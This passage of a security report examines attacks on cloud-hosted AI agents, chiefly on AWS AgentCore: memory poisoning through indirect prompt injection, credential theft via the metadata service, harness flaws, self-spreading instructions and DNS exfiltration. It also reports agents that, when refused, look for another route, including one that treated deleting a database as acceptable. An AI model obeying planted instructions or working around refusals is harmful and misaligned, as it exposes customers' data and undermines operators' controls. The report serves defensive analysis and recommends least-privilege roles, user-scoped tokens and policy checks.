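Planted memories may expire. In Unit 42's starter-toolkit test, memories were set to last 30 days, which is still much longer than credentials that last a few hours. While a planted instruction still works, an attacker could also use it to plant another. The model may follow the instruction in some sessions and not in others, which makes the problem harder for the owner to reproduce.

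#### Poisoning memory without stolen credentials

An attacker doesn't always need the role's credentials to plant a memory. In another experiment, Unit 42 planted one in Amazon Bedrock Agents through indirect prompt injection. The attack required the agent's memory feature to be on and a user to open a malicious web page or document through the agent. The malicious text caused the agent to include the attacker's instructions in its summary of the session, and the platform added that summary to the prompts that direct the agent in later sessions.

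The instructions came from web page content, which a model may have learned to distrust, but the agent later read them as its own notes. This gave them some of the advantage that a malicious skill has.

Poisoning the agent's memory required no excess permission. An agent with memory has to be able to write to it, so one of the two permissions in the retailer's minimal policy is enough. The number of customers affected depends on how the memory is organised. If the support agent keeps a separate record for each customer, a visitor who poisons their own record mainly affects their own future conversations. If it also stores general lessons that it applies to every customer, a single visitor could affect all of them.

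Stolen credentials remove this separation unless the policy enforces it. Because the role serves every customer, it can usually write to every customer's record, and so can an attacker who steals its credentials. Poisoning memory with a stolen role may therefore affect many more people than poisoning it through the chat window, even if both leave the same kind of text behind.

*ZombieAgent*, from another security company, Radware, reports that rules implanted in an agent's memory may run each time somebody uses it, often before it answers the user's question. It also describes how a compromised agent could collect addresses from a mailbox and email similar instructions to new targets. Each new agent would have to read and follow those instructions, so the spread would depend on the success rates discussed above. At low rates, it might die out quickly unless the compromised agent has a very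 large address book.

### What a narrow role would have saved

Suppose that in each case the agent's role had covered only its own resources.

| Case | Permissions that did the damage | What the attacker would still have had |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCorruption | Reading, writing and invoking across the region, and reading stored secrets | The public agent's own memory, image, secrets and business data |
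| Agent God Mode | Reading any image, which revealed the memory identifiers, then opening any memory | The first agent's own image and memory |
| Unit 42's memory poisoning by web page | Writing the agent's own memory | The same as before, because the agent needs this permission |

A narrow role would have confined the first two attacks to one agent, but it would not have stopped the credential theft in AgentCorruption, which happened before the role's breadth mattered. In its security guidance, AWS tells customers to limit the role to what the agent needs.

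Several permissions contributed to the damage in AgentCorruption. The researchers could see past conversations with read access to memory and influence future ones with write access. Access to secrets matters most outside AWS, because a key for another company's service may keep working long after the agent's own credentials have expired. Permission to invoke other internal agents was the least reliable for the attacker, since each agent's model might refuse.

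The order in which an operator fixes them also matters. If the retailer restricted invocation but left the memory permissions broad, an attacker could still plant instructions in the finance agent's memory and wait for an employee to use that agent. Because the policy would no longer list the finance agent as one the support agent may invoke, the formula would understate the attacker's reach. Restricting write access to memory prevents this.

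Removing the 34 excess permissions from the retailer's role protects payroll and job applications. But one role still serves every visitor, so a thief could cause a serious loss by copying all the orders, including customers' addresses, and all the past support conversations.

Narrowing the role afterwards doesn't undo what an attacker did with the old one. Torkura makes this point about memory, saying that least privilege stops the access but not the persistence. An operator who has been running agents under a broad role would have to correct the policy, search the agents' memories for planted instructions, and replace any keys the role could read, since the attacker may have copied them.

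### How broad agents' roles are in practice

The available surveys come from security vendors and mostly measure related problems, such as unused access. Arrakis Security studied thousands of agents in its customers' production environments over 12 weeks, and Help Net Security reported the results in October 2026.

About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days. A quarterly schedule could explain some of the 60-day gaps, but not the 180-day ones. The idle agents kept their credentials and connections. An outsider could start about a quarter of them through a webhook, a web address that triggers an automated task, because those agents didn't verify who was calling. That would make nearly a fifth of all enabled agents both idle and open to outside callers.

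Idle agents add to an attacker's reach because the attacker can start from one or invoke it from elsewhere. Nobody is likely to notice odd replies from an agent with no users. If three of the retailer's twelve agents were left over from old projects, their roles would still count fully in the formula.

Arrakis also found that 70% of agents had at least one connection it classed as sensitive, a broad category that includes cloud storage, marketing platforms and AI services. Some agents had administrative privileges, but the published summary does not include their share. Another 19% used non-expiring keys embedded in the agent's configuration. Such keys would be especially useful to an attacker who can read other agents' configuration files, as Unit 42 did through a container image.

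Token Security, which sells identity management for AI agents, reported a similar pattern in the spring. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026), Token Security's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, says that 65.4% of the chatbots in the company's research had never been used but still had working credentials. He blames quick experiments and unclear ownership, and notes that business users often set up these agents without the usual access review. The company also found that 51% of the chatbots' external actions relied on hard-coded credentials.

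Both companies sell products for the problem they measured, and their customers may not be typical. A customer may be more careful than other companies, or may have sought an inspection because it already had a problem. Both companies found a lot of unused access, and this is more informative than the exact percentages because the two sets of figures cover different kinds of agent.

Neither study compared the number of actions and resources an agent's cloud role permits with the number the agent uses, so they can't show how common the 36-to-2 ratio in the retailer's example is. They also can't show how many companies put an AgentCore default role into production despite AWS's warning. Token Security found that 81% of cloud-deployed agents run on frameworks that the customer manages. Many of those agents may never have had a platform's default role, but someone at the company then had to write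 a role for them, and a person in a hurry can also use a wildcard.

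## Why the attack can succeed without a software vulnerability

A wildcard in a role's policy isn't a programming error. The cloud interprets it correctly and permits exactly what somebody wrote. The same can be true of every other step in an identity takeover, which is why some researchers say the attack needs no software vulnerability. Their argument has four premises:

1. The agent may adopt instructions written by someone other than its operator.
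2. The cloud checks whether the role may make a call, not whose wish the call serves.
3. The role permits something harmful.
4. The agent has a tool that can make the call.

If all four conditions hold, an attacker who can get text to the agent can cause the harm while every component works as specified. The retailer's support agent meets all four even with a carefully written role. It takes requests from strangers, its role grants access to the whole orders table because any customer may ask about a parcel, and its lookup tool accepts any order number. A visitor could get it to look up someone else's order without exploiting a bug in the harness, the tool or the cloud.

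The argument shows only that such an attack is possible. How often it works depends on how readily the model follows the attacker's text, which the premises don't quantify. The premises also cover only steering the agent. To steal credentials, the attacker must also be able to make the agent take an action that can access the role's credentials.

### Goel's model and experiment

Goel, who works at Microsoft, made a detailed version of this argument in May 2026. The paper's threat model assumes that agents are "benign but fallible" and that the infrastructure "functions as designed". Attackers can't change the agent's code or the infrastructure, so they have to work through what the agent reads. The paper doesn't cover software vulnerabilities.

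The absence of a vulnerability is therefore an assumption of Goel's model, not a finding. Assuming it is a fair way to show that harm is possible without a bug, but it can't show what share of real attacks happen that way.

Goel applies the model to a coding agent, an agent that starts automated build pipelines, and a company-wide assistant. The pipeline case adds to the four premises because the agent can cause changes that its own permissions would not allow. It may run in a tightly restricted container but be allowed to start a pipeline that holds production credentials. Goel calls this privilege amplification, and it is similar to the way one agent's reach includes the permissions of another agent it can invoke.

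Goel's paper also includes a small experiment with an agent that ran on GPT-5.1 and could read and write files, run commands, send web requests and start a pipeline. The agent did each of four kinds of task ten times without a defence and ten times with one, for 80 runs in total.

| Unsafe behaviour | Defence | Unsafe runs without it | Unsafe runs with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the command shell when file tools were enough | A list of allowed tools | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
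| Following instructions planted in repository files | A content filter | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Reading secrets from the machine's environment | Removing the secrets | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Running pipeline scripts that sent secrets out | A policy check | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The defences that limited what the agent could use or run did better than the filter that looked for malicious text, as one would expect if planted instructions are hard to tell apart from legitimate ones. But ten runs are very few. Even if the content filter had no effect, a gap as large as the one between nine and five would appear about one time in seven. An agent with a 25% chance of misbehaving in each run would complete ten runs without misbehaving about 6% of the time.

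The defences also had an easier task in the experiment than they would in many real jobs. Removing secrets works well if the agent doesn't need them, but the support agent needs access to orders to do its job. Goel presents the results as an illustration and says the rates apply only to this setup. GPT-5.1 is older than the models in the 2026 injection tests, so the 90% figure shouldn't be read as a current success rate.

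### Official definitions of a vulnerability

Whether the attack can succeed without a software vulnerability depends partly on how "vulnerability" is defined, and official definitions differ. The CVE Program, which assigns identification numbers to publicly known vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Its definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy".

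A related catalogue, CWE, lists types of weakness, which are conditions in a component that could contribute to a vulnerability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines vulnerabilities more broadly, to include exploitable weaknesses in an organisation's procedures and internal controls. NIST describes a misconfiguration as an incorrect or suboptimal configuration that may lead to vulnerabilities.

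By NIST's definition, these attacks do need a vulnerability. A role that lets a public chat agent read the payroll is an exploitable weakness in the retailer's internal controls, and so is a design in which only a sentence in the agent's instructions stops one customer from seeing another's orders.

The claim is defensible if it means only that no component has to depart from its specification. In that case, there is no faulty line of code to correct. CVE's definition is harder to apply because an implicit policy is not written down, so a vendor and a researcher can disagree about what it was.

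### Susceptibility to injection as a defect

Developers train their models to resist prompt injection, measure how often the models fail, and report lower failure rates as progress, so it is reasonable to call a model defective when it follows an injected instruction. The Common Weakness Enumeration has an entry, CWE-1427, for products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish that data from the developer's directions.

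This defect is unusual, though, because nobody can completely specify which sentences a model should follow. Developers also cannot remove it by correcting a particular line of code, as programmers do with SQL injection. They can usually report only that fewer attacks worked in testing.

The objection to the word is correct, but the argument still holds because it requires only that the agent *may* adopt an outsider's instructions. A model that never did so would refute the argument, but no developer has produced one.

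Gee Rittenhouse, who oversees several security products at AWS, and Eric Johnson, a fellow at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, write that "the model is never the control" in guidance covered by Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026). On this view, an operator who relies on the system prompt to keep users away from each other's data has made a design error, however well the model behaves. This is sound engineering advice, though it also suits AWS because it places the error with the customer who designed the agent.

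### Checking the user's authority

The cloud can take into account the person behind a request. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes an example in which sales and finance employees share one AgentCore agent. Each employee logs in and receives a token that includes their department. AgentCore validates the token before the request reaches the agent, and can pass the employee's department on to other services the agent contacts. The database then returns only that department's records, whatever the agent requests.

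With this design, a sales employee can't get finance records by manipulating the agent. The second premise therefore describes an agent that runs under one role for everybody, an arrangement that clouds don't require and that an operator can change.

The weakest part of AWS's example is the filter that limits the agent's document search results by department. AWS notes that this filter operates in the application and recommends separate document collections with their own access policies where customers need stricter isolation.

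Even with every check in place, the cloud can verify only who the user is, not whether the user wants a particular call. If a finance employee asks an agent to summarize a supplier's invoice, any call the agent makes because of an instruction hidden in the invoice would still carry the employee's authority. A malicious email can get an agent to use a finance director's token in the same way.

AWS's engineers conclude that "no amount of prompt manipulation can bypass those boundaries". That is true of the boundary between sales and finance, but the invoice attack never crosses it. Giving the agent a role with fewer permissions would help. Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026) reports that AWS chief executive Matt Garman thinks an agent should inherit at most the employee's own permissions, and expects many jobs to need fewer.

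The approach is also hard to apply to agents that work without a user. A stock-control agent that runs every night has no user token to present. Goel recommends tokens limited to the user's own permissions, but notes that they need extra infrastructure and reduce what the agent can do on its own.

### Over-broad default roles

AWS's own tool wrote the role, so it would be odd to say that the retailer misconfigured it. Unit 42 attributes the wildcards in the starter toolkit's roles to a design that favours easy deployment over least privilege. According to AppSec Labs' *there is no safe starter kit*, AWS's position is that the defaults are "for development and testing only".

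Calling the broad default role a vulnerability seems fair, especially as people tend to leave working settings alone. CWE has entries for incorrect default permissions and for resources that start with insecure defaults, so it is well established that a default can be a product weakness. There is a case for AWS's position, since the cloud enforced the policies exactly as written, customers could read them, and a broad role lets a newcomer try the product without first learning how to write permissions. These points explain why somebody might choose such a default, but they don't show that it was safe.

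That concession weakens the argument less than it might seem to, because the third premise requires only that the role permit something harmful, even if the agent needs that permission. Even a perfect default role would have had to let the support agent read every customer's orders.

### The metadata service and IMDSv2

A stranger in a chat window shouldn't be able to obtain cloud credentials, so there is a good case that the open metadata service in AgentCorruption was a failure of isolation. Zenity argued that "the isolation failure is at the platform level, not the tool level". SC Media described the attack as server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker gets a server to contact an address the attacker can't reach directly. Security teams have long treated SSRF as a vulnerability.

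AWS's virtual machines kept sessions apart, and nobody broke out of one agent's machine to reach another's. But AWS did not separate a program from the credentials issued to it, and ordinary cloud machines don't either.

AgentCore's Code Interpreter is a clearer example of failed isolation. According to zabuqasem, in *Cracks in the Bedrock*, AWS advertised the interpreter's sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external network access". Unit 42 found that code in the sandbox could still look up internet domain names and use those lookups to exchange data with the outside. That behavior did not match AWS's description, whereas AWS now documents that code inside an AgentCore machine can obtain the role's credentials.

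AWS's change to the metadata service in February 2026 addressed part of the problem. Under the older protocol, IMDSv1, a program could get credentials with one simple request to the right address. IMDSv2 requires the program to first send a different type of request to obtain a session token, then include that token when it asks for credentials.

This stops many ordinary request-forgery attacks. Suppose the retailer's agent has a tool that takes a web address and returns a preview of the page. An attacker who controls only the address can't make that tool obtain a session token or attach it to a second request. IMDSv2 also rejects token requests marked as forwarded, which protects against some badly configured proxies.

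It doesn't stop software that can make both requests properly, which any legitimate program on the machine must be able to do. A command shell or a script bundled with a skill can make them, and a web tool may also be able to if it lets the model set every part of a request. In BeyondTrust's route, a cloud user runs commands inside an agent's machine, which gives the attacker this kind of control without involving the model.

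Once credentials leave the machine, IMDSv2 doesn't limit where they work or what they permit. It is also irrelevant to steering, because the attacker never needs to see the credentials. The objection about isolation therefore applies to credential theft but doesn't affect the four-premise argument.

### The AgentCorruption dispute

Cornelißen gives the following timeline, which comes from Zenity.

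| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 25, 2025 | Zenity reports the access to the metadata service |
| January 12, 2026 | Zenity reports the over-broad default role and how far it reaches |
| February 14 | AgentCore moves to IMDSv2 only, and all newly deployed agents start with it |
| February 25 | AWS says it is working on the underlying cause; the default role is unchanged |
| April 12 | AWS closes the first report as "informative" |
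| June 22 | Zenity checks again and finds the role's permissions unchanged |
| September 29 | Zenity finds a much narrower role, which can no longer invoke other agents, read private conversations or use AWS's Secrets Manager |
| October 8 | Zenity publishes |

"Informative" is a standard status in bug reporting, usually meaning that a report contains useful information but doesn't describe something the company needs to fix. After publication, an AWS spokesperson told the news sites CSO Online and The Next Web that the research showed "expected and documented behavior".

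AWS's account of how the system worked seems to be correct. The metadata service gave credentials to software inside the machine, the credentials worked, and the cloud enforced the role's policy. None of these components malfunctioned. AgentCorruption is therefore an example of an attack that succeeded without a software vulnerability, at least once the model had agreed to the request.

Calling the behaviour "documented" is a weaker defence than it sounds, because AWS published its page on credentials management only after Sonrai Security's report, and its warning about the toolkit's roles only after Unit 42's. Documentation added after a report shows customers that AWS accepts the behaviour, but it can't show that earlier customers knew about it or that the behaviour was reasonable.

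AWS also changed both things Zenity reported, which shows that it could reduce the risk without waiting for customers. The changes don't amount to an admission, since companies often tighten systems that meet their specifications. The metadata change came 51 days after Zenity's report. The change to the role took between five and nine months. SC Media places it in September, but Zenity knows only that it happened between the checks on June 22 and September 29.

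Zenity has the better case under CVE's definition of a vulnerability. Most operators who put an agent on a public website would assume that visitors couldn't take its credentials and read other agents' conversations, and that assumption could reasonably count as an implicit security policy. Zenity has a commercial reason to use the word "vulnerability", and AWS has one to avoid it. Because they agree on most of the facts, their disagreement is largely about what customers were entitled to expect.

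### CoreBreak and other attacks that needed a bug

Some attacks on agents do depend on a component doing something it shouldn't. The Hacker News (2026) reported on CoreBreak, a pattern of flaws that Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, co-founders of Stealth, presented at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. They found that software from AWS, Google and the web development company Vercel could run an agent's tools without checking that the model had asked for them.

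The AWS flaw, CVE-2026-18830, was in AgentCore's managed harness and has a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. A logged-in caller could put a ready-made tool call in the last message of a request, and the harness would run it without first calling the model. AWS fixed this by adding a check for such messages. The fix covers the whole managed service, and customers didn't have to do anything.

CoreBreak makes the first of the four premises unnecessary. The model never runs, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade it, and even perfect resistance to injection would not have helped. The attacker could still use only the tools and permissions the agent already had. Fixing CoreBreak did not stop visitors from persuading the model to make the same call.

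Attackers needed different kinds of access to exploit the flaws at the other companies. In Google's Agent Development Kit, an attacker who could alter an agent's session history could forge a person's approval of a sensitive action. Google's fix compares each approval with the original call. To exploit Vercel's flaws, an attacker needed malicious code already running in the agent's sandbox. Vercel's software accepted any process that appeared to be an approved helper, and now requires a one-time authorisation tied to a call the model actually made.

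Two bugs in AgentCore's software library are closer to prompt injection. The library's function for installing packages in the Code Interpreter didn't check package names properly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports that BeyondTrust used a specially written package name to run commands in the sandbox and read the interpreter role's credentials. AWS fixed the check, BeyondTrust found a way past the fix, and AWS fixed it again.

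The harmful name could come from a document the agent had read, so an attacker might use prompt injection to trigger the bug. The attack also needed a vulnerable version of the library and an interpreter with a role attached. BeyondTrust found that the attack did not break the virtual machine's isolation, and the damage again depended on what the role permitted.

### What depends on the label

CoreBreak provides the clearest evidence that whether a behaviour is labelled a vulnerability doesn't depend only on the behaviour itself. Ingber and Ivgi say that AgentCore's harness is built on Strands, AWS's open-source toolkit for agents, which has a similar shortcut that runs a tool without a model turn. AWS treated the problem as a vulnerability in its managed service. For Strands, the researchers say, AWS called the behaviour the customer's responsibility and changed the documentation.

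In the managed service, AWS itself accepted the outsider's message, whereas a Strands application is exposed only if its developer lets outsiders supply or alter structured message history, which many developers won't do. But a code change proposed in April 2026 would have removed the shortcut. It was closed in June without being adopted, and The Hacker News found the shortcut still in place on August 5.

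| Case | AWS's classification | Who had to act | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreBreak in the managed harness | Vulnerability | AWS | Injection through the model |
| The similar shortcut in Strands | Documented behaviour | Developers who accept outsiders' message history | The shortcut itself, as of August 5 |
| Package-name bugs | Two vulnerabilities | AWS wrote the fixes; customers have to upgrade | The need to keep untrusted package names away from the function |
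| Metadata access in AgentCorruption | Expected behaviour | AWS changed the protocol | Access for shells and scripts |
| Default role in AgentCorruption | Expected behaviour | AWS narrowed the default; customers have to check older roles | Whatever the agent's own work requires |

Under AWS's shared-responsibility model, AWS secures the platform and the customer secures what it builds and configures there. This works reasonably well when the division is obvious. With an agent, however, AWS may supply the machine, the harness, the tools and the default role, while the customer supplies a few paragraphs of instructions. If the combination is insecure, it isn't clear that the customer misconfigured anything.

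Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, told Observer that customers need independent ways to test the controls when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the agent platform and the security controls. The Strands and AgentCorruption cases support her point, because in both AWS had a large part in deciding whether its own product was at fault.

The vulnerability label also affects what customers hear. Vulnerability numbers are listed in public databases that security teams and their scanning tools check automatically. In its CoreBreak bulletin, AWS told customers that the managed service had been exposed before July 31, so they could look for suspicious tool calls from that period even though they had nothing to install. Documentation is easier to miss because a team that deployed an agent last year has no particular reason to reread the setup guide.

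Google fixed two related flaws in its development kit but gave a vulnerability number only to the forged-approval flaw. The researchers said this was because that flaw affected the default configuration, while the other affected a newer optional mode. A company using the optional mode would have had to find the second fix in the release notes.

Customers with older AgentCore roles have a similar problem. When a provider narrows its default permissions, it doesn't usually rewrite existing roles, because they belong to customers' accounts and changing them could break working agents. If the retailer set up its twelve agents in the spring, they may still have the old permissions. The new default would protect a thirteenth agent, but the retailer would have to find and replace the older roles itself.

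Patches can stop attacks that rely on a specific mistake. AWS closed CoreBreak's route into the managed harness in one change, and customers can close the package-name route by upgrading. IMDSv2 also helped, but it removed only the easier ways to reach the credentials.

When a visitor talks the support agent into looking up a stranger's order, the lookup is working as the retailer designed it. The retailer would have to change that design to stop this, because no update from AWS would.

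## Limiting what a hijacked agent is authorised to do

The retailer can make its support agent less likely to follow an outsider's instructions by vetting skills and choosing a more resistant model, but neither measure rules this out. Authorisation controls limit what the agent can do if it does follow them. AWS tells customers to assume that an agent may use any permission it has, and to judge each permission by how much harm the agent could do with it outside its intended job.

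### One narrow role per agent

A hijacked agent can do only the harm its role permits. Giving each agent its own role, limited to the actions and resources it needs, greatly reduces that harm. The support agent needs three permissions: to read the orders table, to read its own memory store, and to write to that store. A broad default role that also covers the other agents' memories and lets it invoke any agent would give it 37. Both counts exclude the permissions to call the model and write logs, which every agent needs.

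A least-privilege role is harder to write for an agent than for an ordinary program. A reviewer can list every cloud call an ordinary program makes by reading its code, but an agent's code shows only which tools the model can choose, not which ones it will choose or with what arguments. AWS's open-source tool IAM Policy Autopilot reads a developer's code and drafts a policy. Cloud Security Alliance's *security for ai building not security for ai buildings* mentions AWS's warning that the tool prioritises working policies over minimal ones. The draft is still better than a wildcard policy, but someone has to remove the permissions the agent doesn't need.

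Roles also grow because developers add permissions as an agent gains tools and seldom remove the old ones. An agent that started with read-only access can end up able to delete records. Observer reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to name the people responsible for their agents. Without a named owner, an agent has nobody to review its role, though naming one doesn't itself block any calls.

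A security team can contain a careless role with a permission boundary, a second policy that sets the most a role can ever permit. An agent can also narrow its access for a single operation. AgentCore applies the execution role to everything the agent does, but the agent's code can ask AWS for temporary credentials to another role and attach a session policy to the request. Leaving aside policies on the resources themselves, those credentials permit

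*E* = *R* ∩ *B* ∩ *S*

Here *R* is the set of permissions in the role's policy, *B* the set in the boundary and *S* the set in the session policy, and ∩ keeps only the permissions that appear in all three. If the role's policy allows reading, changing and deleting return records but the session policy allows only reading, anyone using the credentials can only read them.

Session policies partly answer the objection that useful agents need broad access, because an agent may need many permissions over a week but very few for any one call. However, the agent's code requests the narrower credentials, so an attacker who can run commands in the machine could presumably request the same role without the session policy. Session policies therefore protect better against an attacker who misleads the model than against one who can run commands. For very dangerous actions, the retailer needs a role that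 the support agent can't obtain.

The retailer can also protect the agents that a hijacked agent might call. AWS's *Secure multi-tenant AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resource-based policies* describes policies that customers attach to an agent to control who may access it and under what conditions. If the finance agent's policy explicitly denies access to the support agent's role, the support agent can't invoke it, even if an old role still contains the permission.

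### Identities for individual agents

At its re:Invent conference in December 2026, AWS announced IAM for Agents, which gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials, according to ITPro. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* contrasts this with letting agents work under a human employee's permissions.

Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes what appears to be the same feature, which is in preview and can distinguish between agents running under one role. AWS assigns each agent's identity using information from the service that runs it, so an agent can't simply claim to be a different one. Customers can use these identities in access policies, so the retailer could let only the finance agent read payroll even if the stock agent shares its role.

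The new credentials are fairly short-lived. According to 林 (2026) in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*, signed tokens last at most an hour, and certificates last 12 hours unless an administrator sets a shorter limit.

An identity proves which agent is making a call, but not who wrote the instructions behind it, so a hijacked support agent would still pass an identity check. Giving an agent a new identity doesn't narrow its access either, because an agent with a broad role keeps all of that role's permissions, as KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* points out.

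The separate agent identities that Google and Microsoft offer have the same limit. They stop a permission meant for one agent from spreading to the rest, but an administrator still decides how much access each agent gets.

### Passing on the user's authority

Even a narrow role lets the support agent read every customer's orders, unless the agent uses credentials that carry the user's authority. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, published in August 2026, sets out how the agent that sales and finance employees share does this. A request to the customer database goes through these steps:

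1. An employee logs in, and the login service issues two signed tokens that state the employee's department. One gives access to the agent, and the other is for obtaining database credentials.
2. The web application sends both tokens with the employee's question. AgentCore checks the access token's signature, expiry and issuer, and rejects anyone from outside the two departments before the agent's code runs.
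3. The agent's code presents the other token to AWS's Security Token Service, which issues temporary credentials.
4. That service checks the token, including whether the login service issued it for this application. It copies the department into the new credentials as a tag and sets them to expire after 15 minutes.
5. The agent queries the database with those credentials. The cloud compares the tag with the key of the requested records and refuses any that belong to another department.

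The agent can't change the department without invalidating the token's signature. Its own execution role has no access to the database, so an attacker who steals that role's credentials from the metadata service can't use them to read customer records.

The design has a few weak spots. The agent's code handles the employee's token, so an attacker with a command shell might copy it and act as that employee until it expires. The agent's code also adds the department filter to searches of company documents, so someone using the role's stolen credentials could presumably search without the filter.

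Outside services such as Salesforce need a different method because they don't recognise AWS roles. Passing the user's token along unchanged is risky, since a tool that receives it may be able to use it elsewhere. HKU SPACE's *Implement on-behalf-of token exchange for multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, a repost of AWS guidance, warns that this turns every downstream tool into a confused deputy. In AWS's design, AgentCore exchanges proof of the user's identity for a token that Salesforce issues for that user. Salesforce then applies its own sharing rules. AgentCore keeps the long-lived client secret, so the agent never holds it.

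A newer AWS product, IAM Credential Broker, offers a similar service for other companies' software and clouds. ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場* reports that an agent acting for a user gets only that user's permissions. After the user approves access once, the broker renews the tokens without asking again. This is convenient for long tasks, but an attacker who takes over the agent a week later won't trigger a new consent request.

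#### The support agent's permissions, recounted

The retailer could adapt the database part of this design by putting a customer number in the token instead of a department. Because the cloud's rule compares the tag with each record's key, the retailer would have to organise the orders table by customer number. A customer who typed in a stranger's order number would then get nothing, and the person who hid instructions in a delivery note would not get other customers' addresses.

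| Arrangement | Memory | Invoking agents | Orders table | Requesting customer credentials | Total | Customers whose orders one steered session can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad default role | 24 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 37 | All |
| Narrow role | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | All |
| Narrow role and customer tokens | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | One |

Customer tokens leave the total at three but limit the possible loss to one customer's orders instead of the whole orders table. Login tokens also block BeyondTrust's attack route, which is to run commands inside an agent's machine.

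The two memory permissions remain a problem because AWS's example separates customers' data in a database, documents and Salesforce, but not in agent memory. Unless the retailer separates it there too, a thief with the role's credentials could still read every customer's past conversations.

An anonymous visitor has no authority to pass on to the agent. The retailer could have the agent answer only general questions, such as how long returns take, until the visitor logs in. For customers without an account, the retailer could send a one-time code to the email address on the order and issue a token that covers only that order. Some people will give up when asked to log in or enter a code, and the retailer has to weigh losing those conversations against the risk of letting anyone read the whole table.

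### Checking each tool call

A role can determine whether the support agent may use a refund tool, but it isn't a good place to cap the refund amount. A policy engine can set that cap because it can block harmful uses of a tool the agent needs.

On AgentCore, the model proposes a call and the harness sends it to a gateway, which checks it with the policy engine before running the tool. The engine applies fixed rules outside the agent's code, so an attacker can't use a prompt to get an exception. If no rule permits the call, the engine denies it. Rittenhouse and Johnson call this default denial the most critical pattern in agent security in guidance they wrote in September 2026, according to Help Net Security.

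An operator can undo default denial with a single rule. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors*, another repost from AWS, gives the example of an insurance company whose policyholders may see their own claims but not a summary of everyone's. One rule permits all authenticated users to call every tool, and a second forbids policyholders to use the summary tool. The second rule overrides the first, so policyholders can't use the summary tool. But if the company adds another tool, every authenticated user can call it until somebody writes a rule forbidding it.

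The retailer would do better to permit each tool by name. It could allow the order lookup only when the customer number in the call matches the one in the customer's token, and allow refunds only up to a fixed amount. Amazon gave a similar example when it announced Policy in AgentCore in December 2025, a rule that blocks refunds above $1,000.

An attacker could still request twenty refunds of $900 and collect $18,000 without breaking that rule. Preventing this requires stateful authorisation, in which the engine considers earlier calls when deciding whether to allow a new one. *AWS Dogwood* (McDaniel, 2026) describes an AWS offering that provides this for agents. The same approach could stop an agent from sending email after it has read text from a stranger.

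The engine checks only calls that go through the gateway. AWS notes that an agent with a command shell can contact AWS services directly. A thief with stolen credentials doesn't use the gateway either. The retailer therefore still needs the narrow role. It should also remove the command shell from the support agent, which doesn't need one to look up parcels.

#### What agents do after a refusal

Clubic reports that Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told the technology news site The Register that an agent that is refused permission tends to look for another way to reach its goal. In his example, an agent told to upgrade a database considered deletion an acceptable step, though no attacker was involved. Amazon got better results when it told agents why they couldn't do something.

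Telling an agent why an action was refused makes sense when it has made an honest mistake, but if an attacker is steering the agent, the explanation may also show the attacker which rule to work around. Blocking one action does little if the agent can get the same result another way.

Amazon uses two levels of rules for its own agents. Fixed rules prohibit actions such as deleting whole servers, and a second set of limits depends on the task and the user's intention. These task-based limits could help with the malicious invoice. If an employee asks only for a summary, the agent gets permission to read the invoice but not to pay anyone, so a hidden instruction to send money fails. The limits would help less in the retailer's chat window, where the attacker is the user whose intention helps set them.

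#### Rules with a mathematical proof

AWS Greenlight turns rules that a company writes in plain language into enforceable ones, and uses mathematical logic to prove that an agent will stay within them. AWS claims that a company needs to test each rule only once (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*).

Even if a proof establishes that an agent can't break the formal rule, assuming enforcement covers every way the agent can act, the company may have written the wrong rule. For example, "Never share customer data" would prevent the support agent from telling customers their own delivery address. The retailer would need an exception, and a badly written one could give an attacker access to customer data.

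According to Inside IT, Greenlight also derives rules from a company's procedures and its agents' past behaviour. Past behaviour is a poor guide if an agent has been doing things it never needed to do, or if an attacker was steering it at the time.

### Network limits and the metadata service

To steal an agent's credentials, an attacker has to get them out of the agent's machine. The support agent needs to contact only the orders database, the carrier's tracking service and a few AWS services, so the retailer can block all other outbound traffic. Blocking that traffic would probably have stopped the agent in AgentCorruption from sending its credentials to the researchers' server.

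AWS also recommends a data perimeter, a set of policies that restrict access by identity, resource and network. These policies can make AWS reject the role's credentials when someone uses them from an unfamiliar computer. They can also limit an agent to trusted resources. Without that limit, a list of approved addresses that includes AWS might let the agent copy records into an attacker's storage bucket there.

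Network limits protect much less against steering, because the calls come from the expected machine. The support agent also has to reply in the chat window, so a stranger can receive data there without the agent contacting a suspicious address. In the build-pipeline attacks that Novee Security demonstrated, the agent leaked secrets by posting them on a public page it was supposed to use. Domain-name lookups also need restricting, since Unit 42 used them to get data out of AgentCore's supposedly isolated interpreter.

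On AgentCore, blocking the metadata service completely would break the agent's legitimate tools, which get their credentials there. The retailer can instead limit the ways an attacker could reach the service. Besides removing the command shell, it could restrict any web tool to approved sites and run generated code in a separate interpreter with no role attached. A filter that searches code for the metadata address, like the one Sonrai Security bypassed, is a weak substitute.

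### Keeping three capabilities apart

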